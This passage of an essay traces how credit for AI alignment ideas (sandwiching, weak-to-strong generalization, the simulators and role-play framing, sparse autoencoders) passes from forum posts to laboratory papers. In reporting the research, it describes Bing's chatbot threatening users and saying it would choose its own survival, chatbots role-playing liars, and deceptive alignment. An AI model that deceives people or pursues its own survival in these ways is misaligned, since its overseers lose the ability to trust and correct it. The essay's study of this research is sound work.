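Such a supervisor would need to know when to trust a result, and the experiment was less encouraging on this point. When the group's combined answer carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The method of combining answers may partly explain this overconfidence. It multiplies the probabilities that the four people give to each choice, then scales the products to add up to 100%. Someone who chooses (B) with 60% confidence is treated as giving about 13% to each alternative, so if all four do this, the combined probability of (B) is already about 99%. This method assumes that the four judgments are independent, but all four people had consulted the same assistant.

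### A weak model in place of the human supervisor

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to get a "strong ceiling", an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

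If the large model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the small one. Burns and colleagues hoped for more, because a model that has read enough to write complicated code presumably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to point to the right task, and the large model could draw on its own knowledge for the answers. They measured how far this happens as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

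PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

The weak score is the small model's, and the weak-to-strong score is the large model's after training on the small model's labels. If the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the large one 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. The measure is less stable when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 62%, a one-point change in the large model's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

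The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 standard language tasks, the large models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where a model must find the best move, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

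The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, which is what a reward model does in training with human feedback. This task was the closest of the three to actual alignment work, and it had the worst results. The large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training with human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

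They improved some of these figures. For the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked in every setting. Of the methods EleutherAI examined in a later blog post, only a version of this confidence term showed possible signs of consistently improving the results.

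The experiment may have been easier than the real problem in two ways. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also seen a great deal of human text about similar tasks, but nobody will have written superhuman answers for future models to learn from.

OpenAI's experiment is closer to Cotra's proposal than Anthropic's was in one respect. In her proposal, expert programmers train a copy of the model for comparison. The strong ceiling provides that comparison, while Bowman and colleagues had no such copy. In other respects, OpenAI's experiment is less like her proposal. The small model labels its examples once and never questions the large one, so the experiment tests how a model learns from bad supervision, not how a supervisor might improve. It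 also involves no non-experts, and one of Cotra's rules of thumb was that a project without people probably doesn't count.

### Credit in the two laboratory papers

Bowman and colleagues credit Cotra throughout their paper. They describe their technique as "based closely on the as-yet-untested *sandwiching* proposal", take their medical example from her, and credit her again in the caption of the first figure. In the conclusion they call the work an attempt to make concrete a proposal "first outlined in Cotra (2021)", and they also thank her for feedback. But they mention neither her nor sandwiching in the abstract, where they introduce "an experimental design" in general terms, so someone who reads only the abstract would think the design was Anthropic's own.

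The reference list gives her post's title, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, followed by "AI Alignment Forum" where a journal's name would normally go. It lists a forum post by Hubinger the same way.

The phrase "first outlined" may give Cotra slightly more credit than she claimed. She wrote in a footnote that the idea was not original to her and that others, especially people at OpenAI and DeepMind, had thought along similar lines. She thanked Jared Kaplan, among others, for comments on a draft, and Kaplan later helped oversee Anthropic's experiment. The post was partly a written record of conversations among people who already worked at or near the laboratories. As with Hubinger and the sleeper agents, some of the people who had informally shaped the idea became authors of the paper that tested it.

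Burns and colleagues mention sandwiching in one sentence of their related-work section. They write that their setup "resembles" a proposal of that name "which uses weak and strong humans", and they cite "Cotra, 2021" and "Bowman, 2022". The second citation is to *Artificial Sandwiching*, a forum post by Samuel Bowman, rather than to the Anthropic paper. Its subtitle is a question about when researchers can test such methods "without humans", and in the post Bowman considered letting a smaller model play the non-expert. Burns and colleagues therefore misdescribe the post that came closest to OpenAI's own step of replacing people with a model, although Bowman meant the small model to consult the larger one, not to train it.

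The brief mention is otherwise fair. Burns and colleagues asked a different question from Cotra's, and they trace their method to older machine-learning research on unreliable labels and on models that teach other models. OpenAI presented the results to the public as "a new research direction" in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

In the OpenAI paper, Burns and colleagues also cite a report that Cotra wrote with Paul Christiano and Mark Xu on getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite the report on four pages and her forum post on only one, but the text always cites the report as "Christiano et al.", without naming Cotra.

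### What later papers on scalable oversight cite

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 cite this work for different things. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the three texts separately, attributing sandwiching to Cotra, the test of it to Bowman and colleagues, and the training of strong models on weak labels to Burns and colleagues. It also describes sandwiching as "prefigured by Irving and Askell (2019)". Amanda Askell also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, but that paper cites the 2019 article only in connection with debate, another method of oversight.

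In its discussion of how to evaluate oversight methods, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues with suggesting that they be tested using "Cotra's (2021) 'sandwiching' paradigm". This divides the credit accurately, because Cotra described a kind of project, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into a standard test for competing methods.

The remaining three papers cite the laboratories' work for other points. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) cites Bowman and colleagues for the term "scalable oversight", and Burns and colleagues for the point that current training depends on people's ability to judge a model's output. (It dates the OpenAI paper to 2024, the year it appeared in conference proceedings.) *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) names Burns and colleagues in connection with weak evaluators who judge or train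 stronger models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman's definition of scalable oversight and adds that no frontier laboratory has been documented using such methods in production.

None of these three borrowings comes from Cotra. If anyone loses credit through them, it is Dario Amodei and his co-authors, whose 2016 paper Bowman and colleagues cite for scalable oversight in their first sentence. *Comprehension Audits* quotes both definitions, which show that the term's meaning changed from making good use of limited human supervision in 2016 to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills by 2022. A paper that uses the term in the later sense has good reason to cite Bowman, as the *Benchmark* does, but a reader could easily conclude that the term began at Anthropic.

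Cotra has so far received more consistent credit for sandwiching than for sycophancy. Both papers that discuss the sandwiching design name her, but only one of the five sycophancy papers from Ye's list did. A YouTube video for general viewers, Rational Animations' *How to Align AI* (2025), also presents sandwiching as her proposal and Bowman's experiment as a test of it. Two papers and a video are little evidence, and people who write about scalable oversight may know the forum better than those who write about sycophancy.

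The venue is unlikely to explain the difference. Cotra's sycophancy essay appeared on a public blog for general readers, while her sandwiching post was a long, technical text on a specialist forum, so we might have expected academics to find the essay first. The laboratories' crediting practices don't explain it either, since Sharma and colleagues credited her for sycophancy nearly as carefully as Bowman and colleagues did for sandwiching.

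The name of the idea probably matters more. Authors can use "sycophancy", an ordinary English word, without wondering where it came from, but they have to explain "sandwiching" in this context, and the explanation is a natural place for a citation. It also helps that sandwiching is a procedure. Once Sharma and colleagues had tested Cotra's hypothesis about human approval, later authors could cite the test and treat the hypothesis as part of it. Researchers who run or discuss a sandwiching experiment still have to describe the design, which Anthropic's paper credits to Cotra on its second page.

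The word "sandwiching" protects Cotra's credit only as long as people use it. A researcher who trains a large model on a small model's labels can take the whole method from Burns and colleagues, who call it "weak-to-strong generalization" and mention Cotra's proposal in only one sentence, on the fifth page.

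## Simulators and role play, from a pseudonymous essay to a DeepMind paper in Nature

Two laboratories ran versions of Cotra's sandwiching experiment, but the fifth idea reached *Nature* without any experiment. In *Simulators*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 2 September 2022, the pseudonymous author janus described a language model as a simulator. On this view, the beings people talk to are characters that the model produces, and their goals are not the model's. Alignment researchers had long imagined advanced AI as an agent with a goal, and people often talk about a chatbot as if it were one being with opinions and aims.

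### The laws of physics and the exam

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. janus, who wrote the essay while at the alignment company Conjecture, compared the model to the laws of physics and the growing text to something that develops under them. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student, since another might pass under the same laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from a model may show only that the prompt led it to produce a character who would get the question wrong. janus called the model the simulator and the things it produces simulacra.

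When a model writes a story about a detective and a thief, the detective wants an arrest, the thief wants to escape, and both may plan cleverly. The model itself pursues neither goal, and either character can disappear when the scene changes. janus generalised this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability.

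janus also considered the older categories of AI and found that none fitted. An "oracle" tries to give true answers, but a model that predicts human text has to predict people's mistakes too. "Behaviour cloning" suggests a copy of one demonstrator, whereas a language model can continue situations that nobody has ever written about.

Gwern Branwen had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus doubted that Branwen meant this literally, but wanted to rule out the literal reading. janus argued that an agent that cared about predicting text would have reason to write text that is easy to continue, to improve itself and to resist being switched off. Training gives the model no such reason, because it scores the model's predictions of existing text and not the consequences of what the model writes. janus concluded that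 there is no agent behind the roles the model plays.

The argument holds only if training has produced a model that just predicts. Hubinger and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a network might acquire a goal of its own, and janus left open whether this could happen to a simulator. Hubinger was among those who commented on drafts of the essay.

janus reported no experiments and relied on long sessions with GPT-3, some of which ran to hundreds of pages. GPT-3 also wrote parts of the essay, which janus marked, and janus tested the word "simulator" by checking whether the model could supply the right definition. The essay credits the philosopher David Chalmers, who had compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. In a later edit, janus named *Social Simulacra* as the first published work to discuss GPT in this way.

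### What the essay's readers disputed

Oliver Habryka, who had announced the Alignment Forum in 2018, commented on *Simulators* that its core thesis was wrong and had led many people to make confident mistakes. He relied on an argument by Yudkowsky about lists of numbers. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing the primes 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get the first number. A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which for large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Predicting a text can therefore take abilities that its author didn't need, and a model that predicts well need not be re-enacting the author.

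Rohin Shah thought the essay was broadly right but that people had taken it too far. He read it as a rule of thumb for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The rule is to work out what real process most likely produced the text so far, and expect the model to continue as that process would. Shah accepted that the rule fails for large numbers. Habryka replied that the rule mostly restates the training task.

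Another reader, Charlie Steiner, argued that the "world" in the simulation is only the text, and that the model supplies the rules for how the text changes. The model need not contain a miniature Earth with people in it. This reading is consistent with the example of the primes, but it predicts less about what a model can do.

### The game of twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) approached the subject as a problem of language. Taken literally, words such as "knows" and "thinks" make a chatbot sound more human than it is, but they come naturally, and prose that avoids them is clumsy. Shanahan and colleagues proposed applying them to a character that the chatbot plays.

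A developer can make a simple chatbot by placing hidden text before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues as such an assistant probably would. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the hidden text and change the character the model plays. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for them or threatened them. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that the training text is full of love triangles and rogue machines, so when a conversation drifts towards one of these plots, the model will tend to play the matching character.

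They thought the comparison with an actor misleading in one respect, because an actor knows the part in advance. They illustrated the difference with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When a chatbot is the first player, it doesn't choose an object. At each step, the model computes

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. If no object appears in the text, the formula has nothing to hold it fixed.

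By the end of a guessing game, the chatbot's answers might fit a violin, a cello and a guitar. The chatbot then says it was thinking of a violin. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name the cello instead. A person who had chosen the violin at the start would name it every time. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as being in "superposition", a term from quantum physics that here means a probability distribution over them. Each answer narrows the distribution. They see the chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of possible characters that shrinks as the conversation goes on.

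According to a footnote, a chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in notes hidden from the user. Many newer assistants write private reasoning before they answer, so the demonstration works best on chatbots from 2023.

### Apparent deception and self-preservation

People say false things because they are mistaken, lying, or making things up without much thought. Shanahan and colleagues argue that only the last applies literally to a chatbot, which has no beliefs or intentions. But a chatbot can play a character who is mistaken or lying. If its training data end before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France, the 2018 winners, as champions. It is then playing a truthful person whose knowledge is out of date.

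"Role play with large language models" also suggests asking a chatbot the same question many times to tell whether a false answer is invented, a mistake in "good faith" or a lie. An invented answer will vary a great deal, whereas a good-faith mistake will stay much the same. A lie may stay the same too, but a good liar adjusts it to the listener. In the paper's example, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch it. The test would miss a lie about something neither buyer knows, because the dealer could tell both the same story.

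Shanahan and colleagues treat self-preservation similarly. Bing's chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Most characters in the training text who call themselves "I" are human and don't want to die, so a model that continues human-like dialogue may express the same wish. Shanahan and colleagues cite Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which had shown that training with human feedback can make models express it more often. It is less clear what the character would try to save. It might be the servers, the process that handles every user, the current conversation, or a stored state that someone could restore later.

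This account is not meant to be reassuring, because a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part. It would matter little to the victim that the chatbot had no intentions of its own.

### What changed between the essay and the paper

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds submitted *Role-play with large language models* to arXiv on 25 May 2023. *Nature* accepted it on 14 September and published it online on 8 November, according to Imperial College London's record. It is only partly a DeepMind paper. Shanahan worked at both DeepMind and Imperial College, while McDonell and Reynolds were at EleutherAI. DeepMind's publication page marks McDonell and Reynolds as external authors, and EleutherAI also lists the paper.

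The preprint cites "Janus, 2022" twice, first for the view of a chatbot as a superposition of simulacra, and then for the view of the model as a simulator that can generate infinitely many of them. The reference gives the essay's title, date and web address, and the words "LessWrong online forum". The preprint also cites another LessWrong post, by Cleo Nardo, on the range of characters in the training data. But the abstract mentions only role play, so people who read no further would not learn that part of the framework came from a forum.

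Shanahan and his coauthors also drew on their own earlier work. They picture all the ways a text could continue as a branching tree, or "multiverse", and cite a 2021 preprint by coauthors Reynolds and McDonell for the idea. The warning about using human words for language models comes from Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models*. On his web page *Large Language Models*, he presents role play as a way to keep using such words without philosophical error.

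The largest change is in emphasis. janus had discussed role play mainly to deny that there is a role-player. Shanahan and colleagues agreed, writing that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", but they made role play the central idea. They also stated the denial more firmly than janus, who thought it held only if training had not given the model a goal of its own. Shanahan and colleagues don't discuss the possibility that training could do so. They do limit their claims by dealing mainly with base models and warning that further training might blur the line between simulator and simulacra.

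The paper is more cautious than the essay in one respect, because Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents characters internally. Habryka's complaint about such claims would therefore not apply to the paper.

The preprint doesn't cite Chalmers or *Social Simulacra*, two of janus's sources. It also doesn't cite the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, whom janus had quoted and credited, although one of its section headings, "Simulacra and Simulation", is the title of one of his books.

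### Later credit for the simulator and its characters

The passage on the "simulacra and simulator framing" in *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) credits the idea to Shanahan and colleagues alone, although they cited janus in the sentence that introduces it. The passage also changes the idea by describing a model that has "swallowed" countless simulacra and contains every possible one before a conversation begins. Shanahan and colleagues had written that simulacra come into being only when the simulator runs.

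Papers on using language models to imitate people, such as *A Literature Review on Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), also cite the *Nature* version. Both list its volume, page numbers and DOI, a permanent identifier for articles. Janus's essay, as a LessWrong post, has no volume or page numbers. A paper on imitating people may need only the account of role play, so these citations don't show that janus lost credit. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) still uses janus's preferred word in its title, and it cites the *Nature* paper.

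Anthropic credits both texts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They "claim no originality" for these ideas and name six earlier sources, including janus and Shanahan and colleagues. For the concept of a persona, they cite janus and a 2022 work by Andreas, but not the *Nature* paper. Anthropic's shorter announcement says the theory draws on ideas "discussed by many others".

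Marks and colleagues also examined what further training does to the simulator, a question the *Nature* paper had left open. In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, and the model completes the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the model were purely a simulator, there would be no obvious reason for the Assistant's preferences to affect a coin toss that the user reports. Marks and colleagues take the result as evidence against the view that such models only predict text, though they think the Assistant's traits may simply leak into other characters.

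They are less careful with one analogy borrowed from janus. To explain the view that the model has no aims of its own, they write that a simulation engine no more puppets the Assistant than the laws of physics puppet people, but they don't cite janus's essay at that point. Their new term may also draw citations away from earlier authors, just as "weak-to-strong generalization" could draw them away from earlier work on sandwiching.

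### A pseudonym in the reference list

Researchers cited the essay under the pseudonym "Janus", a single word that fits where a surname would go. Marks and colleagues kept the lower-case "j". But the credit stays with the pseudonym, so an employer or university searching for citations under the person's legal name would not find it.

Neither the essay nor the *Nature* paper contains experiments, so the lack of them does not explain why academics would prefer the paper. In the other cases, a laboratory could claim to have added evidence, but here the paper added a clearer account, worked examples and the approval of referees. janus later reviewed the essay and wrote that it mostly said "obvious and uncontroversial things"; the review appears in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*. janus was surprised that *Nature* had accepted a paper presenting the same framework, because neither text seemed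 to contain the kind of claim that academia usually considers substantial.

The citation by Shanahan and colleagues probably made the essay easier to cite, since it gave other authors a complete reference and a respectable example, but there is little sign that it made them more likely to cite it. The 2024 paper on role-play prompting took the framing from Shanahan and colleagues and left janus out. Anthropic had other ways of knowing the essay, since Hubinger, who had commented on janus's drafts, now worked there and also commented on a draft of *The Persona Selection Model*.

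## Where credit is kept and where it is lost

The five cases differ in where the origin text appeared, how close its author was to the laboratory, and what happened to the name of the idea. A dash in the table means there is no clear evidence either way.

| Idea | Origin text and venue | Author's tie to the laboratory | Credit from the laboratory | Credit in later papers | Did the name survive? |
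|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Cotra's 2021 essay on the blog Cold Takes | Gave Anthropic's team feedback | Yes, from Google DeepMind and Anthropic | One of five sampled papers | Yes, with a changed meaning |
| Corrigibility and myopia | 2015 workshop paper by Soares and colleagues; 2019 forum posts by Hubinger and Demski | Soares worked at MIRI; Hubinger co-wrote the Anthropic paper | — | Nayebi credits Soares; Panickssery and colleagues credit neither source | Yes |
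| Deceptive alignment | 2019 preprint and forum series by Hubinger and colleagues | Hubinger is first author of the Anthropic paper | Yes, in the 2023 post that proposed such experiments | Two alignment papers cite it; Li and Fung do not | Partly, beside "sleeper agents" |
| Sandwiching | Cotra's 2021 post on the Alignment Forum | Gave Anthropic's team feedback | Yes, at length from Anthropic and in one sentence from OpenAI | Both papers that discuss the design | Yes, but OpenAI chose a new name for its version |
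| Simulators | janus's 2022 essay on LessWrong | None known | Yes, twice | Anthropic's 2026 paper cites it; a 2024 paper on role-play prompting credits only the DeepMind paper | Partly, behind "role play" |

The table gives little support to the suspicion that laboratories take ideas from the forums without acknowledgement. Four rows have evidence on both steps, and in all four the laboratory's researchers named the origin text. In three of those rows, some later authors left it out. In the fourth, sandwiching, the credit was kept at both steps, but only two later papers discuss the design. The evidence for deceptive alignment is a little weaker than the rest because it comes from the Anthropic team's forum post, not from *Sleeper Agents* itself.

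Credit seems to be lost mostly after the laboratory paper is published, but the laboratories' researchers made that loss easier. The abstracts by Wei and colleagues, Bowman and colleagues, and Shanahan and colleagues don't mention the texts the ideas came from, so a hurried reader could miss those texts without skipping anything that looks important.

The choice of cases may also make the laboratories look better at giving credit than they are. An idea is easy to trace from a forum to a laboratory paper when the paper cites the forum post. If a laboratory had taken an idea without citing anyone, the connection would be much harder to notice, and the idea would probably not be among these five.

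### What the possible causes predict

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Cotra lost credit for her hypothesis about sycophancy before it could become common knowledge. Laban and colleagues and Ranaldi and Pucci credited it to Sharma and colleagues within weeks of Sharma's paper, and authors writing in 2026 still cite the laboratories for the concept. If the idea had been obliterated by incorporation, we would expect citations of both Cotra's essay and the laboratory papers to have slowly disappeared. Merton's own work is a better example. Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) has a passage on the "Matthew effect" in science that does not cite Merton, who wrote the 1968 article of that name.

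The Matthew effect is the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit than obscure ones for similar work. It predicts that credit will move towards the more famous name, whatever the later paper is about. The treatment of Cotra's hypothesis fits this prediction, and so does the 2024 role-play paper that credits Shanahan and colleagues alone for the simulator framing. Other examples do not fit. Hong and colleagues cited researchers at Salesforce for effects that a Google DeepMind team had measured. Li and Fung described models with deceptive objectives without citing Nick Bostrom, who is well known.

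Authors may also copy references from other papers without reading the works themselves, an explanation that Simkin and Roychowdhury proposed in 2003. Errors in copied references should then spread from paper to paper. The sycophancy papers contain errors that could be traced this way, such as Ajeya Cotra's first name spelled "Aleya" and a blog cited as volume 21, but there is no sign yet that either has spread. The four sampled sycophancy papers that omit Cotra all cite Wei and Sharma, whose reference lists both include her, so their authors did not copy either list whole. They either chose to cite the experiments but not Cotra's essay, or took their references from a later paper that had already dropped it.

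If an idea loses credit when a new name catches on, it should keep credit when the original name survives. Sandwiching fits this pattern, since the papers that use Cotra's word credit her. Sycophancy does not, because papers often use the original word without giving credit. Corrigibility is an even stranger word than sandwiching, yet Panickssery and colleagues used it without citing Soares, so a distinctive name is not enough to secure credit. An idea can also have two names at once. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Richard Ngo described an "inner alignment failure, also known as goal misgeneralization", and a search for one term could miss work published under the other.

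The simplest explanation is that later authors cite what they use. If so, people who build tests or remedies would cite the laboratory paper, and people who examine a concept would cite the earlier essay. Most of the sycophancy papers fit this pattern, as does the work on corrigibility, where Nayebi needed the theory and Panickssery and colleagues needed only the questions.

Reuse of experiments does not explain every citation, though. The DeepMind paper on role play contains no experiment to reuse, and an author can borrow Anthropic's poem test without crediting Anthropic with a hypothesis about human feedback. Two of these causes probably work together. Researchers first cite a laboratory paper because they need its experiment. When they later want a citation for the idea behind the experiment, the paper is already on their reference list, and its famous authors make it look like a safe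 choice. Researchers have no obvious reason to look further unless the idea itself is their subject.

### Three texts on sparse autoencoders

In most of these cases, the effects of format and reputation are hard to separate, because the laboratory paper has both a proper reference list and a famous company behind it. Research on sparse autoencoders makes it partly possible to separate them. Between late 2022 and October 2023, three closely related texts appeared in different kinds of venue: a forum report from Conjecture, the company where janus wrote *Simulators*; an arXiv preprint by Cunningham and colleagues; and a text from Anthropic on its own website.

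All three concern a problem in understanding neural networks. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them. They call this superposition, a different use of the word from the one in the example of the undecided chatbot playing twenty questions.

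A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It takes the activations of the first network, *x*, and approximates them as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction that represents one feature, and each *f* is a non-negative number that measures how active that feature is. The researchers train the autoencoder with two penalties, one for errors in reconstructing *x* and another for large values of *f*. The second penalty pushes most *f* values to zero, so only a few features account for any given input.

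Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, first tested a sparse autoencoder on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they could check the answer. It recovered almost all of the features, even when it had room for up to eight times as many as there were. They then tried a small language model, whose true features are unknown. The results looked so different from the artificial ones that they could not tell whether the method had worked. They described the report as preliminary and published it quickly so that other people could build on it.

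Other people soon repeated Conjecture's sparse coding experiment on artificial data. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post from June 2023, describes one replication and mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had done another. Bricken had also commented on Conjecture's report before it appeared. Meanwhile, Sharkey supervised the project that became the arXiv paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

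In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave a much fuller demonstration. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model and focused on 4,096 features from a layer with only 512 neurons. Many of these features had a clear meaning, such as text in Arabic script.

Anthropic's team credited the forum report generously in their related-work section, writing that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". Dictionary learning is the older family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. The team added that Anthropic had been exploring this approach as only one of several. But their introduction mentions unnamed "interim reports" that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and the related-work section also presents the reports as stages of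 that paper. Someone looking for a single reference to the work done outside Anthropic would probably cite that paper, which is on arXiv.

In this case, the idea had appeared in a laboratory's paper before it reached the forum. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge started from an earlier Anthropic paper on superposition, which had listed dictionary learning among the possible solutions. They also cite work on sparse coding from 1996. They contributed evidence that a very simple version of the method could work.

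Two later works cite the forum report, the arXiv paper and Anthropic's text. If format or reputation decided who gets cited, later authors should prefer the arXiv paper or Anthropic's text, respectively. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites all three in its first sentence, along with Anthropic's earlier paper. The forum report appears there as "Sharkey et al., 2022", in the same style as the others. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, lists the forum report first in its references.

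The two reference lists show that a forum text can keep its credit without arXiv or a laboratory's name, but they can't show how often authors leave the report out. Anthropic's text wasn't on arXiv either, but it is weaker evidence against the importance of format because it looks like a journal article, with named authors, affiliations, a publication date and a full discussion of earlier work.

Unlike Cotra's sycophancy essay, the forum report contains a method, advice on settings and a measured result, all of which later researchers could use. This difference may matter more than format or reputation. If authors cite what they use, the report belongs with the laboratory papers rather than the essays, and it should keep its credit as they do. Sharkey's name on the arXiv paper may also help, since people who know that paper will recognize it.

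Goodfire lists Sharkey as the report's only author, omitting his co-authors, Braun and Millidge. It lists only Cunningham and Sharkey for the arXiv paper, although Logan Smith also worked on that project.

Reputation did affect at least one reader. A reviewer on the forum had apparently described the Conjecture report or the arXiv paper as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. A co-author pointed out that the timing made this impossible. The reviewer apologised for confusing the order and rewrote the comment, which now describes the report as an early paper that Anthropic "built on". That may overcorrect slightly, since Anthropic's team wrote that they had been exploring the approach in parallel. The exchange happened under the report, where the dates were easy to check and an author could object. The same kind of mistake in a published paper would be harder to correct.

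### Reference tools and much-cited papers

Researchers increasingly ask language models to suggest references, and this could strengthen the Matthew effect. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the models' choices with people's. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025, hid each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement. They gave each model the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading and the sentences on either side, and asked it to cite as many real papers as the original sentence had. All the conference papers were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized which references were missing.

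The models suggested works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works people had chosen for the same kind of citation. The gap was widest when the citing sentence supported the work. It was much smaller when the sentence disagreed with the work or presented it as a rival, and two of the models then suggested less-cited works than people did. This is unhelpful for essayists, because an author who credits someone with an idea is usually not disagreeing with them.

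Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, including artificial intelligence. The real works they cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model. These figures are less informative than they look because the requests favored famous papers. Half were for "recent and influential" works and half for "seminal and foundational" ones. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the surrounding text to determine what the citation was for.

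Other experiments gave similar results for popularity but not for age. According to *Who Gets Cited?*, Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that models prefer highly cited works, shorter titles and prestigious venues. They also found a preference for more recent work, whereas the models that Liu and colleagues tested chose older papers than people did, by 1.6 to 3.3 years for critical citations. A preference for older work might help an origin text, which is always older than the laboratory paper based on it, but a preference for prestigious venues would not help a blog essay.

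None of this shows directly what the models do with forum posts. Liu and colleagues looked up every reference in a database of publications and discarded those they could not find, which would probably exclude most blog essays. Naser counted a reference as invented if none of three scholarly databases contained a close match, so a correct recommendation of Cotra's essay could have counted as an invention. Naser also suggests keeping only references that at least three models name, since 95.6% of those were real. This is a sensible defence against inventions, but it would tend to remove obscure real works too.

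Personal connections may matter as well. In the conference papers, 7% to 10% of people's citations were to their own work or a direct collaborator's, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' suggestions. Liu and colleagues could trace these connections for only about a quarter of the human citations. Such connections have sometimes kept an origin text in circulation, as when Hubinger's team at Anthropic cited his 2019 paper. A model has no such connections, but it might suggest a forum essay to someone who knows nobody on the forum, if it tended to suggest obscure works at all.

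Liu and colleagues' paper also contains a small example of the habit they study. They suggest that the models' reluctance to criticise other papers may be related to "sycophancy", and they cite only Sharma and colleagues for this "well-documented phenomenon". The choice is reasonable, because they needed evidence that the behaviour exists.

### Two ways a literature review can lose an author

Researchers new to a field often start with a review of it, so an omission there can affect many later reference lists. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to show that AI safety research covers much more than the danger of human extinction. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index mainly peer-reviewed work, and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following the references and citations of 11 influential works, a method called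 snowball sampling, and kept 383 papers after screening.

This design excludes posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations, where they describe the two sites as central to parts of the field and recommend that future reviews include them. An essay on Cold Takes also had practically no chance of inclusion. The database search left out most preprints, but the snowball sampling brought some back, so a preprint such as *Risks from Learned Optimization* could be included if an influential paper led to it.

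Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then used citation counts to choose two works to represent each of eight types of risk. They could defend this rule as neutral, and it keeps out their personal favourites. It also builds the Matthew effect into the review, because the table shows newcomers the works that were already cited most. One of the examples concerns corrigibility, which has been the subject of formal papers for years. Myopia came from forum posts, which could not have been selected by citation count in a scholarly database.

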